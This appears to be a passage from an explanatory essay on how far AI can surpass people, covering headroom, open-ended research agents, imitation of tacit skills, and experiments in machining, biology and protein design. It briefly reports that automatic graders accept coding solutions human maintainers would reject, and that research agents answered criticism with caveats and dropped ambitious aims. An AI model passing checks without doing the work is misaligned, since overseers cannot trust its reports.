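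The limit may also move, because $p$ depends on what a forecaster can find out. Some events that look random to a forecaster who can't read everything are partly predictable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He used to think AI would struggle because it lacks people's tacit knowledge of how things tend to go. He now thinks forecasters often use judgment because a full analysis would take them too long, and that AI can do the full analysis. If that is right, AI caught up in forecasting without acquiring most of the tacit skill.

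### How much room is left

Headroom is the distance between the best present human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Without it, even an extremely capable AI can't do much better than people. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Grace gives forks as another example, since they may already be 95% as good as a fork can be. She also expects little headroom in chaotic systems such as the weather. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only

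$$2 \times \log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ days}$$

and cleverer reasoning about the same measurements can't get around this.

Grace expects plenty of headroom above human performance where thinking time is what slows people down, or where their methods are very inefficient. Mental arithmetic was an example before calculators, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Headroom in competitive tasks may not change the overall results. An AI lawyer might beat any human lawyer, but if both sides hire one, the verdicts could stay much the same. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

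François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, argued in 2026 that intelligence has diminishing returns. He sees intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, and thinks this efficiency has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but thinks people can get much of the benefit by using tools.

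A Go professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million before it won 100–0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. By Chollet's measure, the professional may well be the more efficient learner. But AlphaGo Zero is a much better player because it could get so much more practice. Humanity as a whole has almost certainly played far more than 4.9 million games, so the program may also have made better use of experience than all human players together. A limit on how efficiently one learner can learn therefore does little to limit how far AI could surpass people.

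The 3-SAT result is a reason not to infer a limit from a long lack of progress. Experts had spent decades looking for a much faster method, and many took their failure as a sign that none existed. People are apparently poor judges of how much improvement is possible, even when they can state the question exactly. Their guesses are unlikely to be better in forecasting, where nobody can calculate $p$.

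### From checkable to open-ended

Most work has no proof checker, and people disagree about whether success at checkable tasks carries over to it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that it will carry over quickly. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most tasks give them nothing to practise on. Code is an exception, because the text a programmer writes is the work itself. For most other jobs, such as negotiating a deal or running a large company, the internet holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

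Reed thinks simulated practice wouldn't fix this, because the AI would need some way to tell whether it was improving. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular programming test. He also argues, following Hayek, that what customers want doesn't exist as data until somebody offers them something. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will have to come through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

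*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. It did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the original papers firmly rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. On one of the questions, a second model made nearly all the same mistakes.

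The details suggest that AI needs more than a checker, because knowing that an answer is bad helps only if the AI can think of a better one. The agents had a fairly good checker. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats, and kept going in directions that weren't working. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent.

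Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work. The models are also older than today's best, but newer tests point the same way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

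AI also performs worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies that AI can be worse at a task and still improve at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On one set of realistic legal tasks, the best OpenAI model completed none in March 2026 and about 16% in November. If recent trends continue, he expects models to match experts at judging conceptual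 arguments in the first half of 2028.

There is clearly a gap, but it is less clear that it's growing, because nobody has repeated the same open-ended test for long enough to compare the two rates of improvement. Todd's figures show fast progress from a low level, but completing 16% of a set of legal tasks is still far from outdoing one good lawyer, let alone the whole profession. Forecasting gives him some support, since AI went from far behind to level in about a year on questions that take months to settle. But every forecasting question eventually has a definite answer, while a research agenda or a company's strategy may never get one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test again with newer models and more papers.

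## Whether machines can learn what people cannot write down

The results of much skilled work can't be checked quickly, but some people already do it well. A machine can learn from them by predicting what they would do next, which engineers call imitation learning. Nobody has to state the rules they follow.

Suppose a workshop that makes telescope mirrors records thousands of decisions about where to polish next. Each record contains the situation $s$, such as the measured shape of the surface and the temperature of the room, and the action $a$ that the worker took. A neural network gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network to reduce

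$$-\sum_k \ln p(a_k \mid s_k)$$

over all the recorded decisions $k$. If the network gave the worker's actual choice a probability of 90%, that decision adds only 0.1 to the total. If it gave 1%, the decision adds 4.6. To do well on new mirrors, the network has to pick up whatever the workers were responding to, including clues they couldn't have named.

The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, could use only what specialists had managed to put into words.

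### How an imitator could overtake its teachers

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2023), sets out a model in which an AI can outperform the people it copies, for five reasons. It can average out people's random mistakes. It can answer each question like a specialist in that subject, which no single person can do for every subject. It can fill in gaps between what different people know. It may start with better assumptions about which patterns to expect, and so find some that people missed in their own observations. It can also use people's tacit knowledge in ways they can't.

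The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. Suppose $n$ people estimate the same quantity. They share a bias $b$, and each also makes an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of their answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If people share a bias of 3 units and have individual errors of about 10, one person is typically off by 10.4 units and the average of 25 people's answers by 3.6. An imitator that gives the average answer therefore beats nearly everyone it learned from. But its typical error can never fall below 3 units, however many people it copies, because they all share the same bias. For example, an AI that learned to prepare cassava from cooks who all skipped the same step would also skip it.

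People often have tacit knowledge that lets them recognise good work they couldn't produce or describe. If a network learns to predict their judgements, a computer can use it to score a huge number of candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. Cunningham gives the example of a system trained on people's judgements of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, although he notes that the human writers may have had a slightly different aim.

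When Cunningham wrote this, he had found little clear evidence of imitators beating the best people. Part of the difficulty was that many tests treat human answers as correct, and when the correct answer is whatever most people say, nobody can score higher than the majority.

Imitation also has a weakness that his model leaves out. Skilled drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to steer back. A small mistake can put the imitator in a situation that its teachers never faced, where it is more likely to make another. If each decision has a 1% chance of starting such a chain of mistakes, the chance of making 300 decisions without starting one is about 5%. Developers therefore usually combine imitation with practice, in a simulator or in the real world.

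### Turning left across traffic

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of a skill beyond computers. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the cars, pedestrians, signals and much else at once, and they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for this. They may well have been right about that, but engineers found ways to build self-driving cars without a complete set of rules.

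Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. A person who drove 13,500 miles a year would need 20,000 years to cover that distance. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reports that the company's analysis found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the difference is large and based on a great deal of driving.

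Self-driving cars learn partly by imitation, but they also have detailed maps, practice in simulation, and sensors that measure distance directly in every direction, so part of their advantage comes from doing the job differently than people do. This improves AI's prospects at other tacit skills, because a machine may need only some of what a person knows.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

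A human driver who sees a patrol car parked across the lanes understands what the officer wants, even if the arrangement is unfamiliar. This looks like the social understanding that Collins thinks machines lack. But road closures are rare and vary a lot, so Waymo's cars may have had too few examples. If so, Waymo can collect more and update every car, and the failures should become less frequent. If each new arrangement of cones and police cars still causes failures after that, Collins's explanation will look more plausible.

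### Learning from the best agents and tutors

A machine that imitates skilled workers can also pass their skills on to others. For *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, including those of the most successful agents. With its help, agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average. The increase was 34% among novices and less skilled agents, and there was hardly any among the most experienced.

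The three economists read this as a sign that the assistant was spreading the best agents' tacit practices to everyone else. That would explain why novices gained most, but the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents, which would also help novices most. Either way, it brought weaker agents closer to the best ones without making the best ones much better.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) compared learning from behaviour with learning from interviews more directly. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide to answering a child's mistake. Cho and her colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child had made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to write a guide to how the experts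 think. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each person the interview-based guide, GPT-4o's guide or no guide, and asked them to reply to other children's mistakes.

On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with a guide the experts wrote scored 0.43 below, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations worked no better than the experts' guide, so the benefit seems to have come from the experts' behaviour rather than the model's general knowledge of teaching.

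The scale is a weak point because GPT-4o also graded the replies. It rated replies it had written using its own guide above those of the experts, which could mean that it is an excellent tutor or that its grading favors its own style. The advantage over the interview-based guide was almost entirely in how caring the replies were, with no significant difference in how useful they were.

GPT-4o's additions were fairly simple. Its guide had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies. The knowledge behind these steps is close to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't think to. An observer that reads hundreds of examples can notice what experts take for granted, and in this case GPT-4o also put it into words.

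### A brass part

The evidence from machining is less encouraging. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also made prototype rocket-engine parts, asked leading models to plan how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine, a job most machinists in an ordinary workshop would consider routine. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) reports that most models couldn't even describe the part correctly from the pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes could, but its plans would still have failed.

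The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, so it would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. Gemini missed this. When Karvonen asked about vibration, it suggested the textbook remedy for long parts, supporting the far end, which could easily make such a thin piece of brass bow. It also suggested clamping the part over the spot where a hole had to go.

To solve the bending problem, machinists often start with a much thicker bar and cut it to the final width in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part. Karvonen notes that this contradicts the usual written advice and that people learn it from mentors. He thinks such knowledge goes unwritten because recording every consideration for every part would take far too long and showing an apprentice is quicker, not because machinists are keeping secrets. Most of what a machinist does leaves no record except the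 part, unlike a programmer's work, which leaves a detailed record in the code.

A later test had slightly better results. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer named Andy gave models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, drawings of two lathe parts and asked for plans to make them. He scored each plan on 30 to 50 points. The models reliably avoided bars that were too short to hold, and usually put the operations in a sensible order. But one forgotten step can ruin everything after it, and no model produced a plan that would have worked for the harder part. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't help.

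By November 2026 the best models were much better at the geometry. *MillBill* (2026) tested AI agents by simulating the cutting of 100 parts from a public library. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own code to calculate the tool's movements, left 94.3% of the surface within a tenth of a millimetre of the design. MillBill, a system in which a smaller language model chooses the operations and conventional software does the geometry, reached 97.4%.

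MillBill's software reached 97.0% without a language model, by following a standard sequence of operations and correcting the errors that the simulation revealed, so almost everything the test measures was already explicit. The simulation doesn't check whether anyone could clamp the part, or whether it would bend or vibrate, which are the problems Gemini missed. The test therefore shows rapid progress at planning cuts, but it provides little evidence about whether models have learned the machinist's tacit skills.

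### Beginners in a laboratory

A model that has the right knowledge may still be unable to pass it on to someone who lacks the skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of biology tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

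Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and his colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks. When the researchers pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

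Models of the time did much better on written questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model it compared beat the average human score of 40% on a set of questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments. On another set, about errors in published laboratory methods, all of the models scored below the typical scientist with a doctorate. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that newer models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse at judging which approach an expert would think best.

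Part of the gap between the written test scores and the trial results probably came from the users. Experts write the test questions and include what matters, but a beginner may not know what to mention and may not recognise a wrong answer. Forty percent of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. The models also made mistakes. They date from mid-2025, so a trial with today's models might well turn out differently.

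One result is evidence against the view that hands-on skills need a mentor. Among beginners working without a teacher or AI, 55% managed to keep cells alive, and 69% did with AI. The researchers had expected this skill to be especially hard to learn alone, because people usually learn the care and judgement it requires from someone experienced. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos can apparently convey much of what written methods leave out, at least to people, who already know how to use their hands.

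### Cameras, gloves and smells

If this kind of skill can be learned from video, companies could record far more of it. Noah Smith suggests on Noahpinion that they use smart glasses, gloves and sensors throughout the plant to record workers and test small improvements. His example is refining rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades collecting small chemical tricks that make the refining cheap, and American or Japanese firms can't quickly match them.

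An American refiner can record only the tricks its own workers know, so it would have to rediscover the Chinese ones by experiment. A refiner that already has the best process could use recordings to preserve its skills and copy them to a new plant, but it has little reason to share the recordings.

Andy suspects that machine shops already have an enormous amount of training data on old hard drives, including drawings, the machine instructions people wrote for them, and measurements of the finished parts. The measurements are especially valuable because they show which instructions worked, whereas a video of a machinist doesn't necessarily show whether what the machinist did was a good idea.

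Companies and universities are also making new records. In late 2025 a start-up called Build AI released Egocentric-10K, about 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn by more than 2,000 factory workers. That is only about five years of full-time work for one person, spread over many different jobs. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. Unlike a video of a person's hands, each recording includes the commands that produced the movement.

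Today's general-purpose models are poor at fine physical control. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, found that newer models improved most consistently at giving a robot high-level instructions, but rarely completed a whole task when they controlled an arm's movements directly. Imitation may therefore teach a machine to make a skilled worker's decisions some time before it can do the physical work.

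Cameras also miss some of what people notice. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) describes a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The managers found that it gave them less control than they had hoped. Experienced operators had been walking around the plant and noticing problems from an unfamiliar smell or a change in a sound, and they couldn't smell anything from the control room.

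An AI that learned from that plant's recordings would have the same problem. Suppose an operator closes a valve whenever there is a whiff of oil, which happens on one round in 20. Without a record of the smell, the rounds on which the operator closes the valve look just like the others. The best prediction the AI can make is that there is always a 5% chance of closing it, which is useless for running the plant. More recordings wouldn't help, and neither would a cleverer model. A chemical sensor might, but someone would first have to suspect that smell mattered. (The leak might also change a pressure reading slightly, in which case the AI could do the job without a nose.)

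### What a worker gives away

Skilled workers may not want their skills recorded. Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Zoë Hitzig analyse these workers' incentives in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), and think AI is weakening Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. A shopkeeper might once have been the only one who knew that a regular customer liked peppermint ice cream, but a chain's head office can now find such patterns in its sales records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to extract tacit skills from recordings in much the same way, which would let headquarters own knowledge that used to leave with the employee.

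Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. Everyone then bargains over the profits, and what each person gets depends partly on how well they could do without the others. If one manager learns a little more, the manager's own reward rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}v_{\text{all}} + \tfrac{1}{6}v_{\text{pair}} + \tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{alone}}$$

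The three values of $v$ measure how much the extra learning adds when all three parties work together, when the manager works only with headquarters, and when the manager works alone.

Suppose these are worth $10, $10 and $6 to a manager who owns the café. The reward for learning is then $8. If headquarters owns the café and can also store what the manager knows, the manager has nothing to run alone, so the last term disappears and the reward falls to $5. Headquarters might get more out of the knowledge by running both cafés together, but the middle term would have to be 2.8 times as large to bring the manager's reward back to $8.

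This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build an AI on workers' know-how, since recording it could reduce the supply. The effect would be small for skills that are already common and don't change, because a company needs to record those only once. It would be more serious in a field where people are still working out how to do things, unless the AI could take over the learning. Workers who expect the recordings to replace them have a simpler reason to hold back. A firm could pay them for the recordings or promise them a share of the savings.

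In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that the tacit knowledge in a franchise is often at headquarters, in marketing and managing suppliers, while the local café follows a manual. An AI with those skills could let the café's manager run it without the chain. Whichever way the know-how moved, it would no longer depend on particular people, and an AI can acquire it only under that condition.

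### Matters of taste

Collective tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks belongs to a community, should be the hardest kind for a machine to get from recordings. *Hivemind*, a 2026 proposal for AI assistants that share records of what they have seen their users do, says that such records can begin to capture relational knowledge, but that bodily skills and collective knowledge are "inherently beyond their reach". That seems reasonable for notes written in words, but it is too strong as a claim about machines in general, since driving is a bodily skill and some machines can drive.

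Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a community's taste people can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts, including short stories, jokes, proofs, patents and academic papers, with records of which ones people had voted for, accepted or given prizes. They built two kinds of model to predict these choices. One scored each text on a long list of written criteria, such as whether a story has tension, and combined the scores. The other was a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices.

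To compare them, the researchers used the chance that a predictor ranks a text people liked above one they didn't. Pure guessing gives 0.5. For stories on one Reddit forum, the written criteria reached about 0.665 and the trained model 0.79. The criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.79 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of what the trained model could predict. Across the seven fields, written criteria captured at least 85% in most coding, maths, journalism and law tasks, and less in fiction and peer review. Surprisingly, they also did well on jokes.

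Adding more criteria or wording them better didn't close the gap. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, as Collins's account would predict. When the two predictors disagreed about which of several papers would be cited most, the trained model was right about four times as often. So a machine that doesn't belong to a community can still learn some of the community's taste that the written criteria miss.

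The researchers avoid calling this gap tacit knowledge, because they can only rule out other explanations for it. They also doubt that machines can learn everything. A score of 0.79 is far from perfect, and nobody knows how much of the remainder is luck and how much is taste the model failed to learn. They trained a fairly small model, so a larger one might do better. Predicting which story readers will like is also easier than writing one.

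They also suggest that AI may never do some tasks well. A community may keep changing what it values, so that only people still taking part can keep up. An AI that reads new work and people's reactions every day might keep up too, though it would always be learning from choices people had already made. Their other example, from Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, is writing a genuine love letter. A machine could probably write a letter that nobody could tell from a real one. It would still not be what the recipient wanted, because the letter's value depends on who wrote it and why, which greater skill would not change.

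## How far reasoning can replace physical trials

An AI that learns from skilled workers can pick up only what people already know how to do. Nobody yet knows which compound would stop Alzheimer's disease or how to build a fusion power station that pays for itself, and people have usually discovered such things by trial and error. To beat humanity at this kind of task, an AI would have to succeed with fewer trials or run them faster.

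### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks people who expect AI to transform the world overnight have forgotten about physical trials. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he wrote that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts for a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

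Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the assumption behind this scenario, that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting more data takes experiments, and the cell's metabolism limits how fast those can go, however intelligent the experimenter is. He expects people to simulate cells at high speed one day, but they would still have to check the simulations against real cells, which would be no faster than before.

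Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, so the disagreement is about how much. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepts most of Kelly's premises and reaches a far more optimistic conclusion. Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots won't help. He suggests asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and lists five things that could run short instead:

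- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and hardware take their own time
- data, which particle physicists lack even though they have plenty of theories
- predictability, since some systems are chaotic
- permission, since laws and people's habits rule out many shortcuts
- physical possibility, such as the limit on how many transistors fit on a chip

He expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. He guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but is very skeptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one.

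The estimate depends on a claim about where progress comes from. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. If they drive exactly half, and the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole would go

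$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

times as fast. That is 55 years of progress in ten, near the bottom of his range.

He argues that these discoveries need ingenuity more than trials, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists noticed in the 1980s and turned into a tool for editing genes some 25 years later. But in the 1980s they had noticed only a strange repeated pattern in some DNA. It took experiments, published in 2007, to show that the pattern helps bacteria resist viruses. Much of the delay may therefore have been due to missing facts, and a cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to do those experiments.

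Amodei is more convincing on clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's average benefit divided by the typical spread between patients. A weak drug with $d = 0.2$ needs about 400 patients in each group, and a drug four times as effective needs 25. Better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials, but not necessarily shorter ones. Anyone who wants to know whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives has to wait, unless somebody finds an early measurement that reliably predicts the result. Amodei thinks such a measurement may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing.

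### Fewer trials, or more at once

Suppose a project is 20% thinking and 80% trials, which run one after another. If thinking becomes $a$ times faster, and better choices cut the number of trials by a factor of $r$, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.2}{a} + \dfrac{0.8}{r}}$$

If the AI thinks instantly but needs the same number of trials, $S = 1.25$, which is more or less Kelly's point. If it thinks at the old speed but needs only a tenth of the trials, $S$ is about 3.6. If it thinks instantly and needs only a tenth of the trials, $S = 12.5$. Once thinking takes almost no time, $S$ is $r/0.8$, so the gain depends entirely on how many trials the AI can avoid.

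A laboratory with enough equipment can also run trials at the same time. Suppose engineers want to find which of 1,024 temperature settings is the lowest at which a new alloy fails. Each test takes a week and shows only whether the alloy survived. With one furnace, they can test the middle of the range, discard half of it, and repeat, which takes ten weeks. With 31 furnaces, they can test 31 evenly spaced settings in the first week, then the 31 settings inside the remaining gap in the second. This takes two weeks but uses 62 tests instead of ten. To finish in one week, they would need 1,023 furnaces.

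Suppose an AI could work out from theory that the answer must lie within a particular group of 32 settings. That would eliminate 97% of the possibilities, but with one furnace the search would still take five weeks, half as long as before, because the engineers were already choosing tests that ruled out many settings at once. Reasoning saves far more when the result of one trial gives almost no information about the others. If exactly one of 1,024 compounds cures a disease, and each test can rule out only one compound, eliminating 97% of them in advance cuts the number of tests by a factor of 32.

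With enough equipment to test every compound at once, though, eliminating most of them would save money but no time. The time then depends on how many rounds of trials must follow one another because each builds on the results of the last. If there are $L$ such rounds and each lasts $t$, the project takes at least

$$T = L\,t$$

however many laboratories work on it. If a typical round in biology takes six months, Amodei's 5 to 10 years leaves room for 10 to 20 rounds, and a single year for only two. That is essentially why he doubts the one-year version. He thinks each experiment has an unavoidable delay and that some number of repetitions is unavoidable too, but that a great deal can happen in parallel.

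So the most important trials to avoid are those that must be run one after another. An AI can avoid them by getting something right the first time, or by skipping an intermediate step that people would have needed.

### From half a million designs to thirty

Protein design provides some of the best figures on how many trials a better method can save. Researchers often try to make a binder, a small protein that sticks to a particular spot on a target protein and can be a first step towards a drug. They design candidates on a computer, and a laboratory then makes them and tests which ones stick.

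Older methods for designing protein binders relied on approximate physics, and their success rates were generally below 1%, or below 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. In 2022, *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* found binders for 12 targets using data on nearly half a million designs, or about 40,000 per target. A year later, *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* added a neural network to filter the candidates, but still tested about 20,000 per target. By July 2025, *Latent-X* needed only 30 to 100 designs per target. *BoltzGen* tested 15 designs for each of nine unfamiliar targets and found strong binders for six of them.

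These programs were all specialised, but in November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported results from a general-purpose model that used reasoning and ordinary code. Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs for five targets bound, or 10.9%. More than half of the successes were on one target, and another target had only one. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the specialised program RFdiffusion had achieved 19% in its original paper.

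If every design has the same chance $p$ of binding, the number a laboratory must test to be 95% sure of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance of at least one success, a lab would need to test about 30,000 designs at a success rate of 0.01%, 300 at 1%, and 26 at OpenAI's 10.9%. So even a result that looks mediocre beside RFdiffusion's would have been remarkable with the older methods.

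GPT-6.2 did only part of this by reasoning. It proposed the shapes, but a specialised model chose the amino acids, the building blocks that make a protein fold into its shape, and two others selected which designs to test. OpenAI's models are also poor at predicting a protein's full structure from its amino acids. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its best internal model averaged 0.38, against 0.93 for a specialised program. OpenAI's partner Onava made and measured the selected proteins. Faisal notes that OpenAI published nothing on how tightly the proteins bound, whether they had any useful effect, or whether they were toxic.

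An AI that operates the specialised programs itself does much better. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic's models chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran public design software, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours. People chose the targets and ordered the proteins but made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs, and 354 of 1,320 bound (27%). Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound. This is close to the part of Kelly's scenario in which an AI orders proteins, although these proteins only bind to their targets, which is far short of assembling themselves into a machine.

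Better reasoning accounts for only part of this improvement. The AI needed few trials partly because people had already done hundreds of thousands and recorded the results. The 2023 neural-network filter was based on a study of which earlier designs had worked, and Shanehsazzadeh checked Claude's scoring method on 3,532 designs that other people had already tested. Claude also worked from instructions of about 16,000 words, roughly a third of which explained what an expert designer knows about choosing targets, tools and candidates.

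The drop from 20,000 designs to 30 also saved less time than it might seem to, because the 2023 researchers didn't test their designs one by one. They put about 80,000 designs into yeast cells and sorted the cells together. The larger saving in time probably came from skipping later rounds of laboratory work. The older binders usually needed those rounds to make them hold tightly, but many of Claude's didn't, since 90 of the 354 already bound about as tightly as many useful antibodies do.

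The laboratories still had to make and test the proteins to find out which designs worked. One further target clumped together during the measurements, so neither laboratory could tell whether any of the 120 designs for it had worked. On another target, none of Claude's 90 designs bound. Their computer scores didn't predict this failure, because they were only slightly lower than the scores for a target on which 60% of the designs succeeded.

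Newer software is speeding up the design stage further. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) quotes a doctoral student who took a few days to design an enzyme that breaks down a pesticide, when an earlier, much less effective one had taken months.

### A laboratory that runs itself

When an AI can't avoid physical trials, robots can make them faster and cheaper. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) observed that AI had made slower gains in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on laboratory work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* described an attempt to remove this obstacle by connecting GPT-5 to biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. The model proposed recipes for making a protein without living cells, robots mixed them, and the model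 used the results to choose the next batch.

Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026), an AI-written news article, reports that the lab ran 36,000 reactions over six months, about 200 a day, and cut the cost of a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. A factory on Wright's learning curve would have to raise its cumulative output nearly fivefold to get the same 40% saving. The article also notes that the result covers only one protein and that people sometimes had to intervene.

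It's unclear how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. With 36,000 trials, a conventional search program with no built-in knowledge of biology might also have found a much cheaper recipe. A fair comparison would give both the same robots and the same number of reactions. If GPT-5 reached a cost of $422 after 2,000 reactions and the conventional program took 30,000, that would be strong evidence that reasoning replaces trials.

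The task also suited robots unusually well, because each reaction is small and finishes quickly. Six months allows many daily rounds of reactions, but it is only about a fifth of a laboratory mouse's natural life. Automation could let researchers study thousands of mice at once, but they would still have to wait just as long to learn whether a drug helps mice live longer.

### When a simulation will do

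An AI can skip a trial if it can calculate the result. This works when it knows the rules and the starting conditions, has enough computing power, and is working with a system in which small errors don't grow quickly. Go meets all of these conditions. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence couldn't answer, compares the laws of physics to a computer program. Someone who has the program may still have to run it to see what it does.

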